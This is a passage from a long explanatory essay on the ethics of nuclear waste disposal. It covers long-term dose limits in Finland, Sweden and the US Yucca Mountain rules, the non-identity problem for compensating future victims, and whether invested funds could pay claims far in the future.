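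Between 2011 and 2018, an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project looked for ways to preserve knowledge for longer. It mainly recommended using many methods at once, so that no single failure would erase the knowledge. Several archives would hold full technical records. A short, plain-language document called a key information file would go to many more places and explain where the waste is and why it is dangerous. Local museums, place names and international registers could preserve some of that knowledge even if the archives were lost.

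Surface markers have attracted the most public interest. In the 1990s, expert panels working on WIPP proposed fields of giant stone spikes and warnings in several languages. Markers would be a poor investment at Olkiluoto, because ice sheets have repeatedly covered Finland, most recently until about 11,000 years ago, and another would probably scrape them away.

Some people think it would be safer to let everyone forget the site. A monument could make people curious, and each canister contains several tonnes of copper, which might tempt a poor society that knew about the metal but not about the radiation. Someone who knew nothing about the site would have little reason to dig more than 400 metres into ordinary rock.

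Forgetting the repository would also be dangerous. A drilling crew could still hit it by accident, and a village with contaminated water would not know the source. The people most likely to dig deliberately would have the technology to reach that depth and could probably detect radiation, so records would do them little harm. The village would need those records to trace the contamination. Keeping records also costs little, so it would burden later generations far less than keeping the tunnels open.

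## How much radiation may distant generations receive?

Records of Onkalo could help later generations trace a leak, but regulators first had to decide how large a leak to accept. When STUK approved the repository, it judged that radiation exposure would stay within Finland's limits. Finland, Sweden and the United States set different limits and promise protection for different lengths of time.

A dose limit is the most radiation that a rule allows a person to receive from a facility in a year. Nobody can yet measure a dose in the year 12,000, so the company or agency applying for a licence has to calculate it, and the regulator has to judge whether the calculation is credible.

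### Three limits

The 2001 guide on spent fuel from STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, set a limit of 0.1 mSv a year for the most exposed people. The limit applies while human exposure is reasonably predictable, and for "at least several thousands of years". This wording appears in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), which compares foreign rules with the agency's own. After that period, Finland limits how much of each radioactive substance may escape into the surroundings. Later Finnish rules have kept both kinds of limit.

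The switch is practical because STUK can estimate releases from the repository much further ahead than doses to people. Releases depend on copper, clay and rock, but doses also depend on whether people nearby fish, farm or dig wells.

Sweden limits risk instead of dose. For a representative person in the most exposed group, the annual risk of cancer or a serious hereditary effect may be no more than one in a million. The Swedish rules require a quantitative analysis for the first 1,000 years. After that, the risk limit still applies, and SKB has to consider various ways in which the repository and its surroundings might develop. Under official guidance, the analysis for spent fuel should cover about 100,000 years.

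The American standard, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (eCFR, 2001), applies only to that site. It limits the dose to 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal and to 1 mSv a year from then until a million years. The Department of Energy must show a "reasonable expectation" that both limits will be met. The rule defines this as less than absolute proof. The standard was still in force in July 2026, although the government had abandoned the site in 2010.

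### The hypothetical neighbour

Each rule is based on the dose an imaginary person would receive. Finland's guide assumes a self-sufficient family or small village near the repository, with a small lake and a shallow well. The American rule assumes a person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside a controlled area, drinks two litres of it a day, and has the average diet and habits of people in Amargosa Valley, the nearest farming community.

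EPA placed this person about 18 kilometres south of the repository. Water closer in could be more contaminated, but it is also much deeper, at a few hundred metres compared with about 100 metres near the valley, and pumping it up for irrigation would cost more than the crops were worth. EPA concluded that someone living closer might drink contaminated water but wouldn't grow food with it, and so would receive a lower total dose. Nevada disputed this conclusion, but the D.C. Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted it.

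The Department of Energy must allow for changes in geology, groundwater and climate, but assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they were in 2008, when it applied for a licence. Its calculations for the year 500,000 therefore use a hypothetical resident who eats like a Nevadan of the early 2000s and has no better cancer treatment than existed in 2008. Nobody thinks this is likely, but the rule prevents the applicant from assuming a cure for cancer and opponents from assuming a diet of the foods that absorb the most plutonium.

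### The rules on one scale

Comparing a risk limit with a dose limit requires a factor that converts one to the other. Sweden uses 0.073 harms per sievert. Fatal cancer accounts for about 0.05 of that, the usual assumption, and non-fatal cancers and hereditary effects account for the rest. A risk of one in a million a year then corresponds to 0.000001 / 0.073 sieverts, or about 0.014 mSv a year, the same as one chest X-ray annually.

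| Rule | Yearly dose (mSv) | Yearly harms per million people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.014 | 1 |
| Finland, at least several thousand years | 0.1 | 7 |
| United States, first 10,000 years | 0.15 | 11 |
| United States, 10,000 to 1 million years | 1 | 73 |

Someone who received 1 mSv every year for 70 years would have about a 1 in 200 chance of harm from it. At Sweden's limit, the chance would be about 1 in 14,000.

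The conversion makes the gap look more precise than it is. EPA counts only fatal cancers and uses a factor of 0.0575 per sievert, which puts the yearly risk from a dose of 1 mSv a year at 57.5 in a million. All these factors also rest on the disputed assumption that risk is proportional to dose.

Sweden also takes into account how likely an exposure is. A one-in-ten chance of 0.14 mSv meets its limit, because the average is 0.014 mSv. The American test similarly averages the doses from many simulations, but those simulations leave out people drilling into the waste, which a separate test covers.

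Sweden's limit also depends on the size of the exposed group. Swedish guidance accepts a risk of ten in a million where only a few people would be exposed, such as a household with its own drilled well. That corresponds to about 0.14 mSv, almost the same as the early American limit. The late American limit is therefore between 7 and 73 times as high as Sweden's, depending on how many people share the water. Comparing Finland's late limits on releases with these doses requires assumptions about how people will live.

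None of the three rules requires anyone to pay for a dose below the limit. The American rule permits exposure to 1 mSv a year. If preventing a death is valued at €5 million, as in the chest X-ray example earlier, avoiding that exposure would be worth about €250 a year to each person.

### The case against stopping at 10,000 years

The American limit on doses after 10,000 years exists because Nevada won a lawsuit. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to write a standard for Yucca Mountain "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences (NAS). In 1995 the NAS reported that it saw no scientific basis for a cut-off at 10,000 years. Scientists could assess the geology for about a million years, and the highest doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal, so the NAS recommended testing the repository at the time of greatest risk.

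EPA nevertheless chose 10,000 years in its 2001 rule. The Department of Energy had to calculate and publish the later peak dose, but no limit applied to it. EPA argued that other American and foreign programmes used 10,000 years and that models became too unreliable after that. Lake Barrett had written on the department's behalf that a much longer period would be "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

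A safety test that ends after 10,000 years can miss the highest exposure. Japan, for example, plans near-surface burial for uranium left over from making nuclear fuel. The radioactivity of this waste rises for more than 100,000 years as decay products build up. *Consideration on the Intergenerational Ethics on Uranium Waste Disposal* (Yasuda, Fumoto and colleagues, 2024) reports an official Japanese estimate that people living above such a site could receive a peak dose of 5.9 mSv a year about 200,000 years from now, mostly from radon.

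In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*, Nevada and several environmental groups challenged the 2001 rule, while industry argued that its groundwater limits were unnecessary. To be heard, the environmental groups needed a member who would suffer an injury, and they relied on Ed Goedhart, who lived in Amargosa Valley, 18 miles from the site. The contamination might take thousands of years to arrive, but the D.C. Circuit held that living next to land where the government planned to bury 70,000 tonnes of waste was a sufficient injury. Goedhart could therefore raise a question that mattered mostly to people who would live long after him, but a court might never have heard a similar case about a site with no living neighbours.

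In July 2004 the court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off. It wrote that EPA's reading of the law could be correct only if "based upon" meant "in disregard of". The agency had to follow the NAS's advice or ask Congress for permission not to.

The judges were interpreting a statute, not deciding what the present owes to the far future. As EPA points out on its website, the court also didn't find the 0.15 mSv limit too weak. The judges suggested that the case might have gone differently if EPA had started from the NAS's recommendation and adjusted it for policy reasons.

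Both sides claimed to be pleased with the ruling. Physics Today's *Court rules against 10 000 year radiation safety standard at Yucca Mountain* reports that Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham welcomed the court's rejection of challenges to the choice of site, while Nevada's attorney general, Brian Sandoval, said the project was "stopped in its tracks".

### From 3.5 mSv to 1 mSv

EPA's new proposal, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (August 2005), kept the limit of 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 3.5 mSv a year from then until a million years. The second figure was the difference between EPA's estimates of natural radiation in Amargosa Valley and in Colorado. A future resident of the valley could receive the full 3.5 mSv from the repository and still get no more radiation in total than people in Colorado get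 from nature today.

The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a critic of the project, disputed the arithmetic in its *Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency’s Proposed Rule for the Public* (2005). Much of the difference came from radon that collects inside buildings, which IEER said was a product of construction and not part of the natural background. Leaving it out would have cut the limit to about 1 mSv. A more basic problem with the comparison is that natural radiation may also cause cancer, so the fact that Coloradans live with it doesn't justify adding the same amount to somebody else's water.

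IEER also suspected that EPA had chosen the proposed limit to get the result it needed. In 1999 the Department of Energy had projected a peak dose of 2 to 3 mSv a year, just under that limit, according to IEER's *Rule Seems Designed to Fit Yucca Mountain*. The closeness of the two figures is suggestive but doesn't prove anything about EPA's motives, since the agency had published a separate derivation.

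Another dispute was about how to summarise the simulations. EPA proposed comparing the median, or middle, result with the late limit. Suppose 60 simulations out of 100 give a dose of 0.5 mSv and the other 40 give 20 mSv. The median of 0.5 mSv is well within the limit, but the mean of 8.3 mSv exceeds it. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, objected that half the doses could exceed the limit. That is correct if "doses" means simulation results, but not if it means the doses that different people would receive.

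The group also calculated that 3.5 mSv a year would give 1 person in 36 cancer over a lifetime, and that about half of these cancers would be fatal. EPA's own risk factor implies a similar rate of fatal cancer, about 1 person in 70 after 70 years of exposure. Public Citizen, a consumer group, noted that EPA had previously rejected a limit of 0.25 mSv as too risky, and that the new limit was 14 times higher. The State of Nevada concluded in its *2005 NV comments on Proposed 40 CFR 197* (2005) that the proposal conflicted with both the NAS's advice and the court ruling.

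Most of those who commented on the 3.5 mSv limit opposed it. EPA gave way in its 2008 rule, which lowered the limit to 1 mSv and applied the mean throughout. The separate limits on contaminated groundwater, which the court had left alone, still end after 10,000 years. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* described the rule as the first federal attempt to regulate public health up to a million years ahead.

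By then the Department of Energy had applied for a licence and was projecting a much lower peak, about 0.02 mSv a year on average. If that was right, the repository could have met the early limit of 0.15 mSv for the whole million years. But the projection assumed that the metal packages and the titanium shields above them would last as designed. Nevada would have contested the projection at hearings, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission never held them.

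### Why EPA wanted a looser late limit

EPA argued mainly that uncertainty grows with time. To show this, it modelled a hypothetical repository in which just enough packages had failed to give an average dose of 0.15 mSv at 10,000 years. It then ran the model forward to the peak dose with no further package failures. The gap between the low and high results (the 5th and 95th percentiles) grew about a hundredfold. In EPA's view, nobody could use so imprecise a model to distinguish a repository that gives 0.15 mSv from one that gives somewhat more, so a strict limit would test very little.

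It took the figure of 1 mSv from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow. The ICRP recommends that a member of the public receive no more than this in a year from all artificial sources combined, excluding medical treatment. For waste disposal alone, as Yasuda and colleagues note, it recommends a limit of 0.3 mSv, which leaves room for exposure from other sources.

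EPA replied that Amargosa Valley has no other significant source, so the repository could be allowed the full 1 mSv. This is the weakest part of its case, because the agency was assuming that no other source would appear in a million years while arguing that nobody could predict conditions so far ahead.

EPA's point about foreign rules is more persuasive. Regulators elsewhere mostly treat calculations for the very distant future as rough indicators and weigh them alongside evidence such as the stability of the rock. EPA, however, had to set a limit that could decide whether the project got a licence. A firm limit of 1 mSv may protect people better than a lower target that a regulator can set aside.

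Robert Fri, who had chaired the NAS committee, gave EPA some support. Speaking for himself, he told the Senate in 2006 that the test could become too cautious if EPA extended the period to a million years but kept the same imaginary person. The rule always places someone directly above the worst contamination, while the committee had preferred to allow for the chance that nobody would be there. But the rule makes the same assumption for the first 10,000 years, when the limit is much lower.

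EPA also wrote that the rule "should not be viewed as a precedent for other regulatory situations", so using the same approach for another long-lived hazard requires a separate justification.

### The rolling present

The case for a looser radiation limit in the distant future is ethical as well as technical. In 1997 the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), which advises government on managing its programmes, set out four principles for the Department of Energy in *Deciding for the Future*. Each generation is a trustee for those that follow. No generation should deprive later ones of the chance of a quality of life comparable to its own. Each generation's main duty is to people now alive and the next generation, so concrete near-term hazards take priority over hypothetical distant ones. Nobody should risk irreversible or catastrophic harm without a compelling reason.

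Each generation's duty to the next is often called the "rolling present". Each generation gives its successor the skills, money and institutions to deal with what it inherits, and the successor does the same for the generation after it. People today would then help those living in the year 300,000 only indirectly, through the generations in between.

This is a good description of most of what people do for the future. Parents pay for schools, but nobody saves for descendants 4,000 generations away. It is also a sensible guide when money is short. If the Department of Energy could spend $1 billion either on cleaning up a leaking tank beside a river or on slightly reducing a dose in the year 300,000, it should clean up the tank first.

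But the rolling present assumes that each generation can act on the hazard it receives. That is true of fuel in a storage pool, where the next generation can repair the pool or move the fuel. Contaminated groundwater, however, may reach people who have never heard of the repository or been taught how to deal with the contamination. Disposal is meant to work even if generations stop passing on knowledge and skills, so it is odd to justify a weaker limit by assuming that they will continue.

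The late doses are also less hypothetical than a possible future war. EPA accepted that engineered barriers cannot last indefinitely, and the department's calculations assume that some packages will eventually fail, though nobody knows when or who will be living nearby.

### The case for equal protection

The argument for applying the same dose limit at all times is that a millisievert does the same damage whenever a person receives it. The NAS described a uniform limit as consistent with the principle that risks to future generations should be no greater than those people would accept today. It left society to choose between this and "some other expression" of fairness, and EPA relied heavily on the quoted phrase.

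EPA's limits allow someone farming in Amargosa Valley 10,001 years after disposal to receive almost seven times as much radiation as someone farming the same land in year 9,999. Any legal boundary treats some similar people differently, as voting ages do. But a voting age is needed to keep small children from voting, whereas EPA could have used one dose limit for both periods.

EPA replied that distant generations would get a limit, 1 mSv a year, that protects the public today and that people now accept for themselves. The agency's own rule weakens this reply, because it sets a stricter limit of 0.15 mSv a year for people living near Yucca Mountain while the Department of Energy stores waste there before sealing it. People living near the site 10,000 years later would not have that stricter protection.

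Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, is among the best-known critics of burial. In *Mortgaging the Future* (2005), she argued that EPA's proposal gave up equal protection and, by using the median, ignored the people at risk of the highest doses. EPA answered part of this criticism by changing to the mean, but it kept the two unequal limits.

Her earlier book, *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), argues more broadly that nobody can test a prediction about thousands of years of corrosion and groundwater, and that a lack of evidence that a site will fail is not evidence that it is safe. She also argues that imposing a risk requires the consent of the people who bear it. A nuclear worker can refuse the job or ask for higher pay, but someone born near Yucca Mountain 50,000 years from now can do neither. She prefers monitored storage, which lets the next few generations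 choose a different solution.

Her argument about uncertainty is a strong objection to raising the limit. Engineers who know less about a bridge normally build in a larger margin, but EPA allowed a smaller one. The argument is a weaker objection to burial itself, because surface storage and an open repository both depend on predictions about later governments that are just as untestable.

People in the far future can't consent to either burial or surface storage, so their lack of consent doesn't rule out burial. But it does remove one of the usual justifications for exposing people to more risk. Workers may receive higher doses than the public partly because they chose the job and are paid for it. Distant generations have no such choice, so nothing about their situation justifies a higher limit than the one for people living near the site today.

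### Weaker knowledge or lesser concern?

The rule gives later generations less protection, whatever EPA intended. EPA insisted that it cared about distant generations and merely knew less about them. But suppose the department could prove that people would receive exactly 0.8 mSv a year. The rule would forbid that dose in year 9,000 and allow it in year 300,000. Uncertainty couldn't explain the difference, because the dose would be known in both years.

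The best defence of the rule is that greater uncertainty can raise the mean dose, so a fixed limit could reject a repository only because scientists know less about its distant future. Suppose that in year 9,000 doses of 0.05 and 0.2 mSv are equally likely. The mean is 0.125 mSv, which passes the early limit of 0.15 mSv. By year 300,000 the range has widened, and the two equally likely doses are 0.01 and 1 mSv. The low dose has fallen by a factor of five and the high dose has risen by the same factor, but the mean is now about 0.5 mSv, which would fail the early limit.

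That effect is real, but it doesn't make the higher mean harmless. If risk is proportional to dose, as EPA assumes, the expected number of cancers depends on the mean dose, so people in year 300,000 would face four times the expected harm of people in year 9,000. A regulator could fairly correct for pessimistic assumptions that had inflated the estimate, but if the estimate was unbiased, raising the limit would mean accepting the extra harm.

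A regulator can allow for weaker knowledge without lowering the protection by accepting wider margins of error, relying more on evidence from the rock, or regulating something easier to predict. Finland takes the last approach when it switches from regulating doses to regulating releases. Sweden keeps the limit of one in a million and changes the kind of analysis that SKB must provide.

The Swedish approach comes closer to equal concern, since it sets the same limit for a person in 50,000 years as for a person in 500. But it makes the regulator's job harder, because an applicant can always blame a bad result on uncertainty. EPA reasonably warned against a target that people could exceed "for unspecified reasons and by unspecified amounts". It could have addressed that concern by keeping the limit at 0.15 mSv throughout and stating in advance how much uncertainty it would accept in the later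 calculations.

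## Can people be owed compensation for a choice that led to their birth?

A dose limit protects whoever lives near a repository in the year 12,000, but compensation has to go to particular people. Someone harmed by the waste may owe their existence to the decision to use nuclear power, which is the same decision they would be complaining about. This is known as the non-identity problem.

### The technician and the policy

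In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit uses two imaginary disasters to explain the problem. In one, the Nuclear Technician, a lazy technician doesn't check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank, so a check would have saved them. The technician is to blame even though they did not exist when he skipped the check, just as a man who leaves a trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.

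In the Risky Policy thought experiment, a community chooses between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries, but one carries risks after that. The community chooses the risky one because it brings a slightly higher standard of living in the meantime, and two centuries later a catastrophe follows. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar, 2018) quotes a later version in which the community buries nuclear waste where no earthquake is likely for a few centuries. An earthquake eventually releases radiation, which gives people a disease that kills them at about 40.

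The policy changes who is born, unlike the skipped check. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different child. An energy policy alters people's jobs and incomes, and therefore whom they marry and when they conceive. Each different child then grows up and affects other people's lives. Parfit thinks it plausible that after two centuries, nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. He asks how many people today could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

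Parfit's question was whether it is wrong to choose the policy, not whether anyone should pay for it. Adapted to compensation, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who make a choice owe compensation for it only to those whom it made worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Without the Risky Policy, the victims of the catastrophe would never have existed.
3. The victims' lives are worth living despite the catastrophe, so existing is no worse for them than never having existed.
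4. The policy therefore did not make the victims worse off, and nobody owes them compensation for it.

### Dumping waste in the Pacific

In *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, law professor Gregory Scott Crespi applies this reasoning to nuclear waste. He imagines sealing high-level waste in steel barrels that would last perhaps 200 years in salt water, then dropping them into the Pacific. This would free billions of dollars a year for other uses. People born several centuries later might suffer badly from the radiation, but spending so much money differently would also have changed which people were born. Crespi argues that if they could vote on the dumping, nearly all of them would support it, because their only alternative is never to be born. He concludes that people today owe them nothing and should judge the policy by its effects on those now living.

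He limits this conclusion to what he calls conventional ethical premises, which are secular and consequentialist, and accepts that a religious or Kantian argument might give a different answer. He also doesn't recommend dumping the waste, because he thinks that if most people today want to protect the distant future, governments should respect that wish as they would any other, even if it rests on a mistake.

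The conclusion also applies only to consequentialism as Crespi defines it, where an act matters only through its effects on the rights or interests of specific people. Many consequentialists care about how well people fare, whoever they turn out to be, and they would object strongly to a poisoned ocean. Crespi calls such a principle absurd because he thinks it must favour one group of people who will never exist over countless others. But someone can prefer a future with healthy people to one with sick people without owing anything to the healthy people who never come to exist.

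The imaginary vote also proves less than Crespi suggests. Future people might approve of the dumping as a whole and still want a share of the money it saved, since being glad of a decision doesn't require giving up every claim that arises from it. A payment made after their birth could not prevent them from being born.

### Are the victims' lives worth living?

The premise that the victims' lives are still worth living is the hardest to dispute. A person who dies at 40 may well have had a happy childhood, good friends and children of their own. A leak from a real repository would probably do much less damage than the catastrophe Parfit imagined, and most of the people exposed would never fall ill.

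The argument against compensation could have exceptions. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, imagines a lax policy on radioactive waste that causes deformities in babies and early deaths from cancer. If a baby lived briefly and in constant pain, its life might be worse than no life at all, and the argument would not rule out a claim on its behalf.

A more general doubt is whether existence can make up for an injury. Parfit describes a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a scar on her face. The surgeon has done nothing wrong, because the patient's sight is worth much more than an unmarked face. The victims of the Risky Policy received their lives, but Parfit leaves open whether bringing someone into existence benefits them. If it doesn't, the policy injured them without benefiting them, even though they are no worse off than if they had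 never existed.

### Would they have existed anyway?

Alan Carter (2001), in *Can We Harm Future People?*, argues that the non-identity problem arises only when one treats everybody's actions as a single choice. He imagines workers who can bury a container of waste at either of two sites 30 miles apart. A country's decision to use nuclear power may determine who is alive thousands of years later, but Carter thinks the choice of site is extremely unlikely to do so. If the container cracks and someone comes across it and dies, the workers made that person worse off by choosing that site.

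Carter doesn't explain why the effects of a small act would stay small. A lorry that drives an extra 30 miles holds up other traffic, so a couple gets home ten minutes later. Parfit notes that the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. A small act may have little effect on who is born within a few years, but within a few thousand it could easily change everyone's identity.

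In Carter's example, the workers could not have avoided a death by choosing the other site, because a container there would have killed somebody else. Carter therefore also blames the voters who chose nuclear power, but their decision is the kind that changes who is born.

*Harms to Future People and Procreative Intentions* summarises a different reply from the philosopher Melinda Roberts. Before the community chose its policy, any particular future person had the same tiny chance of being born under either policy, say, one in a trillion. The safe policy would have given that person this chance of a life without the catastrophe, while the risky policy gave the same chance of a life with it. On Roberts's view, the risky policy made that person worse off.

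Roberts's reply works if one judges the policy by the prospects it gave people beforehand. It works less well once a victim exists, because she would almost certainly never have been born under the safe policy. The reply therefore suits compensation for risk better than compensation for harm.

### Does compensation require being worse off?

Harman holds that an action harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it. She rejects the premise that an action harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If harm needs a point of comparison, she proposes a healthy body and a normal lifespan.

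A court can put a figure on a claim by comparing the victim's situation with how she would have fared in good health. Suppose a leak gives a woman in the year 3000 a cancer that costs her €50,000 in treatment and €150,000 in lost earnings. Her loss by this measure is €200,000. The court could not calculate a loss by asking how she would have fared had nobody built the reactors, because she would not have existed.

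An obvious objection is that the policy also gave the woman everything good in her life. Harman replies that the safe policy would have given just as many good things to whoever was born instead. Those benefits cancel out when the community compares the two policies, so it is left weighing serious injuries against some inconvenience. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman treats the choice of whether to have a child at all as harder, since nobody would receive the benefits if the parents decided against it. Energy policy is usually an easier case, because people will be born whichever policy the community chooses.

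Another objection is that the woman has no complaint because she doesn't regret the policy. Harman answers with the case of a man who doesn't regret his imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp because it deepened his understanding of life. His captors still wronged him, and few people would think his lack of regret cancelled his claim to compensation.

The two cases differ because the prisoner was worse off during those years than he would have been at home, whereas no part of the woman's life would have gone better without the policy. But the prisoner's case shows that a person can be better off overall because of an action and still have a claim against whoever did it.

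Harman's definition implies that all parents harm their children by having them, because every child will suffer some pain or illness. She accepts this and says that ordinary parents are justified, because the harms are usually modest and the parents could not have had a child who avoided such harms. This is an awkward way to describe having a baby, but it is easier to accept than the view that poisoning someone doesn't harm them if the poisoner's plans also led to their birth.

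### Wronging people by putting them at risk

Kumar relies on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that people should follow principles for treating one another that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, Kumar doesn't need to show that the policy harmed anyone. A driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle wrongs them both, even if nobody is hurt, because no acceptable principle would let drivers take that risk.

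A contractualist tests a principle by comparing the reasons that people in different positions would normally have for and against it. These reasons don't depend on who the people are, so a driver can owe care to people on the pavement without knowing their identities. A community choosing an energy policy likewise knows that people will live near the waste and won't want to die at 40. Their reason to object to being exposed is stronger than the community's reason to want a slightly higher standard of living. If the community chooses the risky policy anyway, it wrongs whoever ends up living there.

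Kumar argues that these people were put at risk even if they would not have existed under the safe policy, because risk depends on what people could reasonably know at the time. If a couple ignore medical advice to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to reduce the risk of severe birth defects, they put their child at risk even if the child turns out to be healthy. This is true even if nobody can identify the child in advance.

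Parfit had also raised the difficulty, for arguments of this kind, that someone who was glad to be alive might waive any right the policy violated. Kumar accepts that the victims can't wholly regret a decision that led to their births. But he thinks they can still blame the people who made it for caring so little about anyone who would live near the waste.

Kumar makes a convincing case for blame but says less about compensation, only that harm may affect what someone should receive in redress. If the wrong lies in the risk itself, everyone exposed has much the same complaint, which would support compensating them all for the risk. But imposing a risk wrongs people only when it is unjustified, so a community that needed the electricity and buried its waste as safely as it reasonably could may have wronged nobody. Kumar's argument therefore supports claims against a reckless waste programme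 better than it supports payments for the risk that remains after a careful one.

### A wrong without a victim

Parfit accepts that the Risky Policy is worse for nobody, but he still thinks there is a serious objection to it, probably as strong as the objection to what the technician did. His tentative explanation is that an outcome is bad when the people born into it fare less well than other people would have fared if they had been born in their place.

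Parfit tests this view with two medical programmes. One would treat a condition in pregnant women, so that 1,000 children a year were born without a disability they would otherwise have had. The other would advise women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that 1,000 children a year without the disability were born in place of 1,000 different children with it. The government can fund only one. If it cancels the treatment, the children born with the disability would otherwise have been healthy, whereas if it cancels the advice, they would otherwise not have been born. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile.

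Parfit's judgement is a plausible guide to spending on prevention, because it gives a government as much reason to protect people whose existence depends on its policy as to protect anyone else. It gives much weaker support for compensation. His principle explains why the world is worse for having sick people in it, but not why those people in particular should receive money from the people who chose the policy. If the government could do more good by spending the same sum on malaria, the principle would give it no reason to pay the people its policy made sick first. *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* also argues that an impersonal principle of this kind cannot by itself explain what is wrong with pollution that affects future generations.

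Anyone who thinks that the victims themselves have a claim therefore needs something like Harman's account of harm or Kumar's account of risk.

### Reactors, fees and neglected stores

Building a fleet of reactors is a clear example of a Risky Policy, and developing AI would be another. Sweden's 12 reactors changed where thousands of people worked and what electricity cost everyone else. A person harmed by the waste in the year 3000 almost certainly would not have existed if the reactors had not been built.

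Setting the waste fee is different, because many of the people it could hurt are already alive. If the fee is too low and the guarantees fail, Swedish taxpayers may have to make up the difference in 2070. Someone who is 15 today would then be 59 and worse off because of a decision made before they could vote, and the non-identity problem doesn't affect their complaint.

A taxpayer born in 2045 might owe their existence to Sweden's higher discount rate. The rate cut Forsmark's fee by 1.3 öre per kWh, which is worth at most about SEK 130 a year to a household that uses 10,000 kWh, but even small changes can alter when people conceive. In a shorter essay, Crespi gives people born soon after a policy the same standing as people alive today if the policy did not change their identities, and no standing if it did. Two classmates with identical tax bills could then have different claims, depending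 on whether a slightly lower electricity bill had affected when their parents conceived them. Nobody could find out which classmate had the stronger claim, and it is hard to believe that the difference in their origins would matter.

Neglecting a waste store most resembles the technician's failure to check a tank in Parfit's example. If an inspector skips a check this year and a cask leaks in 2040, most of the victims will be people who are already alive or would have been born anyway. But if the leak comes two centuries later, the comparison depends on Parfit's assumption that checking the tank would not have changed who was born. That assumption is doubtful, because the check would have delayed the technician, and eight generations is plenty of time for the effects of that delay to spread. Crespi thinks that even a limited policy would change everyone's identity within a few decades.

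If so, the technician's victims would not have existed without his laziness either. Someone who accepts all the premises must then say that he owes them nothing, just as the community owes nothing to the victims of its policy. It is much more plausible that he wronged them whether or not the check would have delayed his dinner. That is a good reason to reject the premise that only people made worse off can have a claim. Without that premise, the victims of the Risky Policy could have a claim too.

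The non-identity problem concerns only choices made before the victims were conceived. If a tank that needs yearly checks leaks after long neglect, many of the missed checks will have happened during the victims' lives, and whoever skipped those made existing people worse off. A sealed repository needs no checks, so people will have made nearly all the important choices long before it harms anyone. Even then, a government that learned of a leak in 2500 and did nothing would be harming people who were already alive. They would have a claim against that government even if they had none against the people who built the repository.

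### Which future generations?

Céline Kermisch (2015), in *Specifying the Concept of Future Generations*, criticises the nuclear industry and its regulators for treating all future generations as one group. She distinguishes close generations, who remember the waste and where it is, from remote generations, who have forgotten. She accepts the French nuclear safety authority's estimate that people will remember for at least 500 years. Leaving waste retrievable, for example, gives close generations more choice but doesn't help people who don't know it is there.

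Kermisch explicitly leaves aside what anyone owes these groups. But her distinction matters for compensation, because people who have never heard of the waste cannot ask for money. Within a century or two, everyone alive may owe their existence to the choice to use nuclear power, but knowledge of the repository should last for several centuries after that.

Someone born in 2400 would probably owe their existence to nuclear power, but they could still know about the repository, measure a leak and find a government to sue. Whether they received compensation could therefore depend on the answer to the non-identity problem. Someone born in the year 40,000 would probably receive nothing, whatever the answer.

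### Protecting whoever lives there

The dose limits described earlier apply to whoever is in a given position, such as living near the repository and drinking the local water. Similarly, a speed limit outside a school will protect children who were not yet born when the council set it.

Waste funds don't need to identify their beneficiaries, because they pay for work on the waste itself. Sealing the waste in copper canisters, for example, is equally useful to whoever ends up living above it.

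The philosopher Robert Elliot defended a similar idea in terms of rights, in a passage Carter quotes. He argued that whoever comes to exist will have rights, so people today should try to ensure that nobody violates them. Carter points out that this doesn't help if the right is a right not to be harmed and harm means being made worse off. A dose limit avoids that objection because whether someone receives more than 1 mSv a year doesn't depend on how they would have fared under a different energy policy.

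Dose limits and waste funds avoid the non-identity problem in this way, though this is an inference from how they work, not a stated purpose. They do not solve the problem. A regulator can enforce a limit without knowing who will be born, but someone who agreed with Crespi could still ask why there should be any limit for the year 12,000. The answer has to come from a separate moral argument, such as Parfit's view that suffering is bad whoever undergoes it, or Kumar's view that people can reasonably object to the risk. This is enough to justify protection, because both views support having a limit.

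Compensation could work in the same way, although existing rules don't provide it. A law could promise medical treatment and a fixed sum to anyone who received more than a certain dose from a repository. A claimant would have to prove the dose, but not that she would have been better off if her ancestors had burned coal. Once the law was in force, a government that refused to pay would make a living person worse off, and the fact that she owed her existence to the reactors would not excuse it. Lawmakers would still have to decide that people in her position should receive money as well as protection, which dose limits and waste funds have never required them to decide.

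## Could money set aside today reach people in the far future?

If lawmakers promised a fixed sum to anyone who received more than a certain dose from a repository, somebody would have to pay the claims, possibly long after today's companies and governments had disappeared. Compound interest seems to offer a solution. A reactor owner could invest a small sum now, and it would grow large enough to compensate people by the time they fell ill.

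### One dollar at 1 per cent

At a real interest rate r (the rate after inflation), one dollar grows to (1 + r)ᵗ dollars in t years. At 1 per cent, it grows to about $21,000 in 1,000 years. At that rate, a company would need to set aside about €12 today to compensate the woman in the earlier example, who loses €200,000 to a cancer in the year 3000. If a leak injured 10,000 people as badly, the company would need to set aside less than €125,000 to compensate them all.

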